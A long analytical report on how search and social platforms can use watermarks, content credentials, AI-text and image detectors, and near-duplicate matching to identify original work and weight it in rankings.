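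T = −Σ log(1 − Yₜ)

In unmarked text the values of Y are spread evenly, so each term averages 1. A text of 200 tokens will score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. Watermarked text contains more values close to 1, so it scores higher. A score of 260 would give the same z of 4.24 as in the example above.

None of these methods works where only one next word is plausible. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". Watermarks are therefore weaker in factual passages and in most code. This is a problem for search because a copied news report consists largely of names, figures and quotations that the model can't vary.

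Anthropic also says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translates an article, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though all the facts come from someone else.

### Marks in use and who can read them

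Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024 and evaluated it on nearly 20 million live responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 drew more public attention, with some critics complaining that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it and others that it was inescapable because nobody could. Both complaints are partly true, since whether the mark survives depends on how long the text is and how much someone rewrites it.

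Anthropic originally said that future models would carry the watermark. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, including several released before August. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how varied the output is. Files such as PNG and JPEG images also get a C2PA credential.

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Its images also carry C2PA credentials. OpenAI uses both because a credential can hold more information but is easily lost, whereas a watermark holds little but can survive a screenshot. In October OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, which API developers can choose to turn on. Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT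 Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that the company's own tests found that editing can weaken it. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as other partners in Google's watermarking work.

A watermark is useful to a ranking system only if the system can read it, and access varies widely.

| Content | Mark | Who can check it |
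|---|---|---|
| Google's AI images and video | SynthID | Anyone, through the Gemini app |
| OpenAI's images | C2PA and SynthID | Anyone, through a public tool; developers, through an API |
| OpenAI's audio | SynthID | Anyone, through a public tool; developers, through an API |
| ChatGPT text in the EU | textGrain | Researchers first |
| Claude's text | Version of SynthID-Text | Selected organisations |
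| Claude's image files | C2PA | Anyone, through a free checker |

The situation is worst for text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic doesn't include search engines or social networks among its examples. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". OpenAI is also starting with researchers.

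Each company also has its own key, so Google Search could in principle look for Gemini's text watermark but not Claude's. The marketing agency Seer Interactive writes in *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content* that Google has never used its text watermark for ranking. That fits Google's public position, but an outside agency can't verify it.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests a central service that would first look for signed metadata and then pass a text to each participating company's detector. Companies wouldn't need to share keys, but a search engine with billions of pages would have to send a very large number of queries. The service wouldn't cover companies that stayed out. If search engines demoted marked text, people who publish in bulk would have a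 reason to switch to a model that doesn't mark its output.

Puccetti's study also explains why a watermark that survives heavy editing is easier to misuse. Someone can change what a text means while the mark remains, and so attribute the new meaning to the AI company. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to remove. Combining it with a watermark helps, but someone can still remove the metadata and edit the text. For images, other researchers have shown that attackers can remove some watermarks or transplant them onto other pictures. If platforms demoted everything with an AI watermark, someone could harm a rival by adding one to the rival's genuine photograph.

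### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues studied a problem that arises even when credentials and watermarks both work as designed. An AI-generated image carries a watermark, and an editing program then attaches a valid credential that mentions only the edit. A validator accepts the credential and a detector finds the watermark, but neither checks the other's result. Nemecek and colleagues say they know of no system in use that compares the two.

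They generated 500 images with a public model and applied different combinations of watermarking and signing. They also compressed the images, cropped them or simulated screenshots of them to see whether the contradiction survived. Their watermark contains 256 bits, and the detector reports a match if it recovers at least 192 of them (75 percent). By the same counting test as before, an unmarked image would match 128 bits on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is therefore at z = 8, which makes false alarms by chance practically impossible.

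A simple check that compared the two signals sorted all 3,500 test images correctly.

| Valid credential? | AI watermark found? | What a ranking system can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Almost nothing |
| No | Yes | An AI model probably made or altered the image |
| Yes | No | The signer's account stands, with nothing to contradict it |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two signals agree that AI was involved |
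| Yes, but it omits AI | Yes | The credential is misleading or incomplete |

The check distinguished these combinations perfectly, but the test didn't measure whether it can tell photographs from AI-generated images. Every picture in the test was AI-generated, including those in the third row, which had a credential and no watermark. Real platforms would also encounter watermarks from many companies whose detectors they can't use. But where a platform can read both signals, comparing them takes little work, and it would be careless to reward a credential without looking for the watermark first.

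Contradictory signals don't prove deceit, because a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post from a real scene could end up with the same contradiction as someone who generated the whole scene.

### Guessing from the content

AI detectors need no cooperation from whoever made an item, so they are the only tools of the three that a ranking system can apply to almost everything. Engineers train a classifier on examples of human and generated work, and it then scores each new item. Useful clues include recurring phrases and constructions in text, and faint regularities in colour, texture or noise in images.

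Detectors' error rates depend heavily on the test. Those used in the studies of live search and AI answers missed from under 1 percent to about 30 percent of generated articles. At the false-alarm rate Graphite measured for its own detector, a search engine would wrongly flag 42,000 of every million human-written pages, compared with about 13 per million for the watermark test above. Judging a whole site from many pages, as He, Govindan and colleagues did, can greatly reduce such errors, but it doesn't help a witness who has published only one post.

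Detectors may be more likely to mistake human writing for AI text when the writer isn't a native speaker of English. Seer Interactive notes that a Stanford team found seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but hardly ever flagged essays by native speakers. One likely reason is that language learners use more common words, which lowers a text's perplexity, and early detectors often treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. The study dates from 2023, and newer detectors work differently, so its figure should not be used as a current error rate. The finding is still a good reason to test a detector on writing by non-native speakers before letting it affect anyone's rank.

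Edited writing poses a different problem, because it may have no correct label. If a witness writes an account and an AI model polishes it, one researcher may count "AI-generated" as correct and another as an error. A person who reworks an AI draft can also remove the phrases that a detector relies on.

Image detectors have improved a lot on standard tests but less on unfamiliar material. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects results for many of them. The figures below are accuracy in percent.

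| Detector | GenImage, a standard test | Images from 13 unseen models | Unfamiliar subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD (2023) | 70.6 | 77.2 | 71.2 |
| SAFE (2025) | 95.5 | 88.4 | 58.6 |
| CoDA (2026) | 95.9 | 91.0 | 77.7 |

SAFE is 25 points better than UnivFD on the standard test but 13 points worse on unfamiliar subjects, so a platform that chose its detector by the standard test would be making a mistake. Another set of tests included re-digitised images, such as photographs of a screen. The detector DRCT was 89.6 percent accurate overall and 64.3 percent accurate on those images. Another detector, DIRE, was 79.4 percent accurate overall and 1.4 percent accurate on them. Guessing would do much better than 1.4 percent on a mixture of real and generated images, so that part of the test probably contained only generated images, and DIRE classified nearly all of them as real.

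Jia and colleagues conclude that a detector's score may justify a closer look but can't establish who made an image or whether they had permission. That seems right, and it limits how a ranking system can use the score, since nobody looks closely at most of what it ranks.

### Looking at accounts instead

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes another weakness of filters that judge content alone. Groups of accounts use generative AI to produce a unique version of the same low-quality video for each audience. No two videos match, so a filter that looks for known material finds nothing, and each video may look acceptable by itself.

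A large video platform uses a system that also examines how accounts are related. One component looks for channels that appear to belong to the same operation, and another looks for typical patterns of synthetic spam. A language model adapted to the task then helps identify new trends. Over six months, the platform terminated 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels, an average of 2.6 channels per cluster.

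These numbers show that the approach works at scale, but a count of terminated channels can't show how many were terminated wrongly. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, takes the research as a sign that content-based quality filters may no longer be enough for search. The approach would probably work for websites too, since OtterlyAI's capybara articles were also easier to recognise as a group than one at a time. It wouldn't help against a single account that imitates one photographer.

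### How many files still have a credential

Credentials are rare. C2PA's implementation guidance describes the system as "opt-in". IPTC, which sets metadata standards for press photographs, reports in *C2PA content credentials* that 15 of the 6,845 images it had analysed by July 2026 carried a manifest. That is 0.22 percent, up from 0.09 percent in May, when the count was four. With so few cases the exact share is uncertain, but a ranking rule that favoured credentials would have none to favour in more than 99 percent of such images.

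This is partly because many tools never add a credential. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-style labels. The share of generated images with some kind of mark could be much higher than either figure, because a few popular generators make most of the images and companies such as OpenAI now use both methods.

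Manifests also get lost when files are shared. Sean Goedecke gives the example of a picture sent as a Facebook message, which no longer has its C2PA manifest when the recipient downloads it. Platforms re-encode images to save space, and Goedecke notes that a manifest can add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which becomes expensive for a company that stores billions. If one service strips the manifest, copies downloaded from that service will lack it even if every other service preserves manifests.

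Jia and colleagues propose a measure that would suit an audit of this problem. They call it durability, the probability that software can still recover a signal that was in a file at the start after the changes a file typically goes through. Neither the IPTC count nor the survey of generators measures durability, because neither followed the same files from their source. They also don't show how often platforms display surviving credentials to users. Without those figures, it is impossible to say how much of the 0.22 percent reflects stripping and how much reflects tools that never signed anything.

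A missing signal means very little. OpenAI's *Content provenance* tells developers that a "not detected" result doesn't rule out an OpenAI image, because the metadata or watermark may be lost or the image may predate them. The result also doesn't rule out an image from another company's model. The EBU, Europe's association of public broadcasters, points out that OpenAI's public tool can't check videos.

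### Marking fakes or signing photographs

The industry could concentrate on signing what cameras record instead of marking what AI models make. Nikon, Leica, Sony and Google already sell devices that can do this. The case for signing rests largely on incentives, because a photographer wants to keep a credential that sets the work apart, while someone passing off a generated picture as a photograph wants to get rid of its watermark.

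But signing has to be nearly universal before a missing signature means anything, as Goedecke also argues. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be a photograph or a fake, and that fakes never carry a camera's signature. If 1 percent of photographs are signed, an unsigned picture still has a 49.7 percent chance of being real. If 90 percent are signed, the chance falls to 9 percent. Until signing is nearly universal, people with older phones lose out, as do people with good reasons not to attach a device's identity to a photograph of a protest.

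A signature added at capture also doesn't prove that the camera photographed the scene in the image. The Nikon case showed that a camera can sign an image it didn't capture, and a camera that works correctly will still sign a photograph of a screen.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse to marking generated images. If 90 percent of fakes carried a readable mark, an unmarked picture would have a 91 percent chance of being real. This seems easier to achieve because a few companies can turn on marking for all their users at once, whereas replacing the world's cameras takes many years. But people who intend to deceive can choose a generator that doesn't mark its images, so even if 90 percent of all generated images were marked, the share among deceptive ones could be far lower.

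Marking is therefore the better tool for the large amount of generated content that people post without much thought about its origin. Signing is more useful where a publisher is willing to do the extra work and viewers care where the content came from, as with news photographs. Platforms can use both, but they should not expect either to replace the other.

Signing is much less useful for text. No device can verify that a person thought of a sentence, and a signature on an article would prove only who published it, so the site that copied Rogers's article could have signed its version too.

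### True signals and stolen work

Even if every signal were accurate, it would not show whether a text was copied. An honestly labelled AI translation would carry a strong watermark. If a plagiarist retyped a news report by hand, the copy would have no watermark, and a detector would correctly classify the text as human-written.

These tools are most useful for the generated flood picture. Its maker presents it as a photograph, so a watermark showing that it came from an AI model contradicts that claim. The same watermark on an illustration labelled as AI would only confirm the label.

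Pictures can also be copied without AI. Suppose an account downloads a photographer's unsigned picture, crops it, and saves it in a program that adds a credential. The credential truthfully records an edit, there is no AI watermark, and a detector correctly identifies the picture as a photograph. The photographer's upload has no credential, so on these signals the stolen version looks better documented than the original. A real photograph of last year's flood, posted as if it showed today's, would also pass every check.

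## How a system can tell which version came first

Credentials, watermarks and detectors each describe a single item, so a ranking system has to compare items with one another to find copies. It then has to group the versions of each work and decide which one is the original. Grouping alone doesn't identify the original, because if A resembles B, B resembles A just as much.

### Comparing word sequences

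Near-duplicate detection usually starts by breaking each text into overlapping sequences of words. The software then compares the two sets of sequences, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two texts is the number of word sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts combined. The sentence "The river flooded the old market on Monday night" contains seven three-word sequences. A copy that drops the last word contains six of those seven, so the similarity is 6/7, or 0.86. The paraphrase "On Monday night, floodwater from the river swept through the old market" contains ten sequences and shares only "on Monday night" and "the old market" with the original. Its similarity is 2/15, or 0.13, although the facts are the same. With five-word sequences, it would be zero.

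A billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. A method called MinHash avoids this by turning every sequence into a number and keeping only the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with different numberings, sorts the results into small sets called bands, and picks out the texts that agree on a whole band. For a collection of 10 million newspaper articles, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, used 15 bands of two numbers each:

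P(match) = 1 − (1 − J²)¹⁵

Two texts with a similarity of 0.8 almost always match, and two with a similarity of 0.3 match 76 percent of the time. Even at 0.05, 4 percent of pairs match, which produces many false matches when nearly all pairs are unrelated. On online news and patents, the same settings produced 40 times as many duplicate pairs as the researchers' neural model, so the researchers switched to much stricter settings. Loosening the threshold is therefore a poor way to catch paraphrases.

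In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) applied MinHash, with five-word sequences and a threshold of 0.6, to 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The method linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and left out many articles' near-copies. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers examined, 123 shared a source, most often a news agency or a common owner. The other 27 matched because of standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82 to 97 percent, but also removed seven correct ones.

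The software then joins linked pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. This caused few problems with the news articles, since 98 percent of those in the larger groups were direct near-copies of the earliest article in their group.

### What survives a rewrite

Metales and colleagues tested the same detector on 200 articles that they had edited as a newspaper might edit agency copy, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30 percent. It detected 92 percent of them. They then had three language models rewrite the articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The detector detected none of the 600 rewrites, whose typical similarity to the originals was 0.04 to 0.06.

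A system can find many of these copies by comparing meanings instead of word sequences. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* reports an average similarity above 0.93 between the vectors of human texts and their rewrites. But two journalists who cover the same fire also produce articles with similar meanings. In Metales and colleagues' tests, typical similarity to the original ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites, depending on the model, and from 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports.

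Training a model on examples of copying makes it better at recognizing copies. On American front pages from 1930 and 1974, a general-purpose model that compares meaning grouped reprints slightly worse than a word-overlap method did, scoring 70 against 75 out of 100. After Silcock and colleagues trained the model on pairs of reprints and non-reprints, it scored 91.5. It still confused articles that contained the same quotation, covered the same story, or updated an earlier report. The study predates the current generation of language models, so it did not include their rewrites.

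Another approach is to look for what an independent reporter would have added. Metales and colleagues extract names, dates, figures and quotations from both articles and compute

Novelty = items only in the later article / all items in the later article

If eight of the later article's ten items also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The researchers treat any article that scores below 0.4 as a copy. Median novelty was 0.21 for rewrites by Microsoft's phi4 model and 0.68 for 100 pairs of independent reports. Only one of those 100 pairs scored below 0.4.

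They also compared several methods, setting each one to flag 5 percent of a set of other articles that looked related to the originals.

| What the software compares | Rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences | 6% | 11% |
| Quotations | 18% | 18% |
| Meaning (Gemini embedding) | 61% | 42% |
| Individual words, weighted by rarity | 64% | 55% |
| Meaning (GTE-large) | 75% | 63% |
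| Names, dates and figures | 91% | 78% |

The table probably exaggerates the advantage of names and figures, because about half of the related-looking articles covered different events. When the researchers used the 100 confirmed independent reports instead, the rarity-weighted words and the Gemini embedding distinguished them from rewrites about as well as the novelty score did. Single words work where word sequences fail because a rewrite mostly keeps the unusual words and changes the phrasing around them.

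Quotations contributed almost nothing. The software counts a quotation as shared only if it matches exactly, so it misses the connection when two articles cut the same quotation differently. Reporters at the same press conference may also quote the same sentence without copying each other.

Tracing only a few copied sentences to their source requires a different kind of search. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches for phrases while allowing for substituted, added and missing words. It was tested on single sentences that GPT-5.4 had paraphrased from a collection of 10,000 documents, and it ranked the source document first 9.8 percentage points more often than its predecessor.

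### Wrong matches and useful derivatives

Even one wrong match in 100 independent reports can be a problem when a major event produces many reports. If software compares a new report with 50 earlier ones and each comparison has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance would be lower if errors clustered in a few unusual articles. With only 100 test pairs, though, the true error rate could also be as high as 5 percent.

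The novelty score also doesn't account for an article's claims about the people it names. "The minister confirmed the payment" and "the minister denied the payment" contain the same items, so a correction could look like a copy of the report it corrects.

When journalists had worked from the same agency story, press release or interview, the test linked only 11 of 63 pairs, because the journalists usually added names and figures. A system that counts independent sources needs to catch these pairs, but a ranking system may be right to leave them unlinked, since the later article gives readers something the earlier one lacks. However, a copier can ask a language model to invent such additions, and comparing names and figures can't show whether an added witness is real.

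Grouping copies can be useful even when nobody knows which version is the original, because an answer engine may otherwise treat three copies of a false report as three confirmations. Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reports attributed to different outlets. For phi4, the figures were 21 and 90 percent. A note that all the reports came from one source made no significant difference to either model. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant increase with repetition, and it rejected the claims when the note was included.

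In a later test, the researchers inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only the earliest report from each group. The share of false claims it accepted from networks of rewrites fell from 67 to 14 percent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell only from 51 to 49 percent. Showing any other single version from each group would have avoided the double counting equally well.

### Choosing the original

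A system that treats the first version it finds as the original can get the order wrong. Suppose a witness posts an account on a new blog on Monday and a news site copies it on Tuesday. If the search engine checks the news site every few minutes and the blog once a week, it will probably find the copy first. Publication dates are unreliable because sites can backdate their pages, and the timestamps in content credentials are also unreliable. Microsoft Bing's *Does Duplicate Content Hurt SEO and AI Search Visibility?* recommends IndexNow, a service that lets site owners notify search engines of a new page. This would help only if the witness knew about the service.

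A system that relies on dates can credit the wrong publisher even when the dates are correct. In Metales and colleagues' groups of articles, the earliest was often on the site of a newspaper that had bought the story from a news agency.

An attribution link is better evidence because it points from one article to the other. The copy of Rogers's article linked to WIRED, and that link identified the original more clearly than any comparison of the texts could. But a copier can leave the link out, and an independent reporter may link to a competitor's story as background. Metales and colleagues suggest that agency credits, ownership records and shared mistakes could also reveal copying, but didn't test them.

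Links from other sites are less useful for telling which version came first, because they show which version people cite. A large site that republishes a small site's article may attract most of the links.

A publisher can also add a canonical tag, a line of code that gives the address of the preferred version of a page. According to Google's *What is canonicalization*, the company treats the tag as a hint. It groups pages whose main content is the same or very similar, then chooses the one that is "objectively the most complete and useful for search users", a description that doesn't mention which page was published first. Search Engine Journal's *Google Uses About 40 Signals To Determine Canonical URLs* reports that other signals can override the tag.

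Google's *Fix canonicalization issues* acknowledges that the company's software may choose a page on a site that copied the content without permission as the canonical version. Google calls this rare but gives no figure. The owner can file a copyright complaint, and Google may demote a site that receives many valid ones. After a publisher fixes the problem, pages can stay in the wrong group for up to two weeks, by which time few people will be searching for most news stories.

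Rewrites may never reach this stage. WIRED's article and its copy appeared one above the other in Rogers's results, so Google had evidently not merged them as duplicates. Translations don't reach it either, because Google treats pages as duplicates only when their main content is in the same language.

### Authorised copies that win

Microsoft Bing and Google give conflicting advice on licensed copies, even though these should be much easier to handle, since the publishers cooperate and the text hardly changes. Bing tells publishers to ask their partners for a canonical tag that points to the original. Google advises against relying on the tag for licensed copies, because the surrounding pages are often very different, and recommends that partners keep their copies out of the index. Some partners insist on canonical tags that point to their own copies, according to GSQi (2025), the site of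 search consultant Glenn Gabe.

Stan Ventures' *Why AI Search Favors Syndication Over Original Content* (2025) summarises Gabe's study of nine publishers whose articles also appear on Yahoo and MSN. In one case, Yahoo's copy ranked above the original in Google's main results, while Google News showed the original. ChatGPT cited the original and Perplexity cited Yahoo. In another, Yahoo came first on Google, Perplexity and ChatGPT. The original won everywhere in only one example, which Gabe called "a unicorn". Nine publishers are too few to estimate how often copies win, but the results suggest that even nearly identical, authorised copies cause trouble.

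Google favors original reporting even when the competing articles are not duplicates. Since 2019 it has kept some original reports prominent for longer, so that follow-up coverage doesn't immediately bury them. It also instructs its more than 10,000 search raters to consider a publisher's reputation for original work. Google concedes that "there is no absolute definition of original reporting", and it has not published figures on how often its systems identify the right article.

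### Matching pictures and videos

Software can recognise a re-uploaded picture by its fingerprint. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour to the right. This gives 64 yes-or-no values. Compression or a slight colour change alters only a few, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half. Cropping or mirroring a picture can defeat this version, so practical systems use more robust fingerprints and compare many moments of a video or its soundtrack.

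YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with reference files that rights holders supply. According to YouTube's *Manage Shorts as a rights holder*, the platform blocks any Short (a brief vertical video) that is longer than one minute and has an active claim. The uploader can remove the claimed material or dispute the claim. A match with a reference file doesn't establish who made the work, and the system can't protect a creator who has supplied no file.

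Fingerprints are also of little use against a generated imitation. The photographer's picture and the imitation may show the same bridge in the same light, but their details differ, much as a paraphrase uses different word sequences from its source. Comparing what the pictures show would match the two, but it would also match every other photograph of that bridge at sunset. The tests on news articles don't show how often this kind of comparison would be wrong for pictures.

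### YouTube's reach and X's credit

On 1 October 2026 YouTube announced that its Shorts recommendations would favour original videos more strongly and show re-uploads to fewer people. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* that the change follows the platform's existing spam policy. In 2018 YouTube already had a rule against paid partners posting widely duplicated videos that they had not been the first to upload (Tubefilter, 2018).

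YouTube's policy applies to channels "primarily aggregating or re-uploading other creators' videos without significant changes". Commentary, distinctive editing and storytelling count as significant changes, but small technical edits and templates don't. In *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, Oberoi (2026) expects that people who post clips from their own longer videos will not lose reach.

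Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube gave no threshold, start date or way for a channel to check its status. Instagram, by comparison, judges an account's posts over a rolling 30 days and shows the account's owner its standing. YouTube also has not published an error rate.

Judging whole channels should prevent many false demotions. If software wrongly marked one original video in ten as a copy, at random, the chance that it would mark most of a channel's 20 original videos is less than one in a million. But errors may not be random. A creator who posts on TikTok first and on YouTube a week later could look like a copier every time if someone else re-uploads the videos in between. The rule also allows a channel that posts mostly its own work to occasionally take someone else's. It concerns re-uploads, so a generated imitation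 may instead fall under separate rules for AI content.

X can record an image's source without any detection. Since late October 2026, users have been able to press on someone's photo and repost it with a link to that person's account on the image. Hutchinson (2026), in *X lets users share credit on reposted images*, explains that views of the new post count for both accounts in Original Content Rewards, which pays users from subscription revenue. Posts with duplicated images previously earned nothing from the scheme. Users now have a reason to keep the source attached, at least if they qualify for payment, which requires a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 timeline views from verified users within 90 days.

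A photographer below those thresholds gets a link but no money. The scheme also relies on the shared post being the original. If the account that posted it copied the picture from the photographer, X will credit and pay that account instead.

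## How much weight a provenance signal should carry

Comparing versions, reading a watermark and running a detector all usually leave some doubt about which item is the original. A ranking system can act on this uncertain evidence through an authenticity term, which is a part of the score or a separate rule that depends on provenance. A term that is too weak leaves copies on top, while one that is too strong lets the system's mistakes push originals far down the results.

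Suppose an AI-generated copy of a news report scores 0.82 for relevance and predicted engagement, and the original scores 0.78. A detector that flags 90 percent of copies and 2 percent of originals has flagged the copy but not the original. These numbers are invented, and real detectors' error rates vary widely.

### Forms of authenticity term

| Form | Example of a rule | Copy | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
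| Exclusion | Never recommend flagged items | Not shown | 0.78 |
| Fixed penalty | Subtract 0.05 from flagged items | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Bonus for verified items | Add 0.05 to items with a valid credential | 0.82 | 0.83 with a credential, 0.78 without |
| Tie-break | If versions of one work score within 0.05 of each other, put the likeliest original first | Second | First |
| Minimum share | Reserve three of ten places for likely originals | 0.82 | 0.78, but may get a reserved place |
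| Penalty for non-disclosure | Subtract 0.05 from flagged items that carry no AI label | 0.77 unlabelled, 0.82 labelled | 0.78 |

Exclusion and a fixed penalty both put the original ahead, but exclusion can do more harm when the detector is wrong. If the detector wrongly flags the only report on a local flood, a penalty of 0.05 may leave it in first place because no other result has a similar score. Exclusion would leave users with no report on the flood.

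Adding 0.05 to the score of every item with a credential produces the same order as subtracting 0.05 from every item without one, even though a bonus sounds kinder than a penalty, because sorting depends only on the differences between scores.

A tie-break affects only items that the system has already grouped as versions of one work, so a mistake usually moves an original down one place. It has no effect on copies that the system fails to match. Engineers also have to decide how to treat the other items in the list. Suppose an unrelated page scores 0.80, between the copy and the original. If the original takes the copy's place, it ranks above that page despite its lower score. If the copy instead drops to just below the original, the unrelated page ranks above both.

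A minimum share for originals works even when it is unclear how many points originality is worth, but the reserved places may not go to the works that were copied. It can also have little effect. In the last round of Yu and colleagues' simulation, originals still held about two of the top ten places, so reserving three would have replaced only one synthetic page.

The penalty for non-disclosure targets deception, so it would lower the ranking of the generated flood picture that someone posts as a photograph but leave an honestly labelled copy at 0.82, still ahead of its original. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), most platforms respond to undisclosed AI use only by adding the label themselves.

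### Deriving the weight

The 0.05 in these rules is arbitrary. To derive a weight, suppose that showing someone an item is worth its ordinary score s, plus an extra amount λ if the item is an original. The system can't be sure whether it is, but the item's signals imply a probability P. The expected value of showing it is:

P(s + λ) + (1 − P)s = s + λP

The system should therefore rank items by s + λP. Engineers can check P against items whose origin they know. λ reflects a judgement about how much relevance or engagement is worth giving up to show an original instead of a copy, and better detection can't determine its value. Even with a perfect detector, λ would have to exceed 0.04 for the original in the example to rank first.

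With a real detector, P also depends on how common copies are. A flag is 45 times as likely on a copy as on an original, so it multiplies the odds that an item is a copy by 45. If 30 percent of the candidates are copies, the odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. A flag raises them to 19.3, which is a probability of 95 percent. Without a flag, the probability falls to 4 percent. The original ranks first if

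0.78 + 0.958λ > 0.82 + 0.049λ

so λ must exceed about 0.044. The same calculation gives different answers for other shares of copies.

| Copies among candidates | Chance that a flagged item is a copy | Chance that an unflagged item is a copy | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58% | 0.3% | 0.069 |
| 30% | 95% | 4% | 0.044 |
| 80% | 99% | 29% | 0.057 |

Many flags are mistakes when copies are rare, and many unflagged items are missed copies when copies are very common. The required λ for this detector is lowest when about 32 percent of candidates are copies, so the 30 percent case is close to the detector's best case.

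A platform that values originality at 0.05 should keep λ at 0.05 rather than raise it when copies are rare, because P already accounts for how common copies are. A flag then lowers an item's score by 0.045 when 30 percent of candidates are copies, which is enough to reverse the order. When 3 percent are copies, the flag lowers the score by only 0.029, and the flagged item stays first. That is reasonable, because 42 percent of flagged items are originals in that case. A fixed penalty of 0.05 would reverse the order in both cases.

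Engineers should measure the share of copies among the items that compete for the top places. In Naver's simulation, synthetic items made up 67 percent of the whole pool but about 80 percent of the top ten. An engineer who used the whole-pool figure would estimate the required λ at 0.049 instead of 0.057.

Raising λ can't move every original above its copy. If the detector's errors on the two versions are independent, it flags only the copy in 88 percent of such pairs and neither version in nearly 10 percent. When it flags neither, both get the same P, so the copy stays ahead however large λ is.

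If the system matches the two versions and exactly one must be the original, the overall share of copies no longer matters, and each version starts with a 50 percent chance of being the original. If the detector then flags only one, the odds that the flagged version is the copy rise to 441 to 1, and λ needs to exceed only 0.0402, barely more than with a perfect detector. This is a strong argument for using a tie-break wherever the system can group versions reliably. The tie-break would still favor the copy in the 0.2 percent of pairs where the detector flags only the original.

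### Originals demoted by mistake

A false demotion occurs when a wrong signal lowers an original's ranking. In a set of 1,000 candidates, the example detector flags 27 of the 30 copies, along with 19 originals. At a λ of 0.05, each of those originals loses 0.029 points relative to an unflagged item. If competing items are 0.005 points apart, each flagged original drops about six places.

Reducing false flags helps more here than catching more copies. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that detector users first set a cap on the errors they will tolerate. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 percent on false positives without losing accuracy. At a 0.5 percent false positive rate, a flagged item in the example would have an 85 percent chance of being a copy, up from 58 percent. Even if the stricter setting caught only 70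 percent of copies, that chance would be 81 percent. But the detector would then miss more copies, so the original would outrank its copy in about 70 percent of pairs instead of 88 percent.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that most detection research concentrates on accuracy and neglects the harm done by false positives. They use conformal prediction, a method that sets the threshold using examples of known origin. For example, to limit false flags to 0.5 percent of human texts, an engineer could score 999 human texts and flag only new texts that score above the 995th-lowest score. The limit holds on average if new texts resemble the sample.

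An overall false-flag rate can hide large differences between groups, though. Suppose non-native speakers write 5 percent of the texts, and the detector wrongly flags 8 percent of those but only 0.1 percent of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.495 percent, so the detector meets the cap even though it wrongly flags non-native speakers' texts at 80 times the rate of other texts. To limit false demotion, a platform should apply the cap to each group separately, which requires test texts from each.

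A more basic problem is that detectors test for AI writing, while the formula requires the probability that an item is an original. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) argues that outside settings such as teaching, people usually care more about who controlled the ideas than about who put the words together. An eyewitness who used AI to polish an account, for example, is still its source.

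Originals polished with AI can make a detector's flag much weaker evidence of a copy. Suppose one original in ten is AI-polished, and the detector flags 90 percent of those, 90 percent of AI-generated copies, and 2 percent of other originals. It then flags 10.8 percent of all originals. If 30 percent of candidates are copies, a flagged item has a 78 percent chance of being a copy. If 3 percent are copies, the chance is 20 percent, so four out of five flagged items are originals. When copies are rare, a detector can make very few mistakes about AI use and still be a poor way to find copies.

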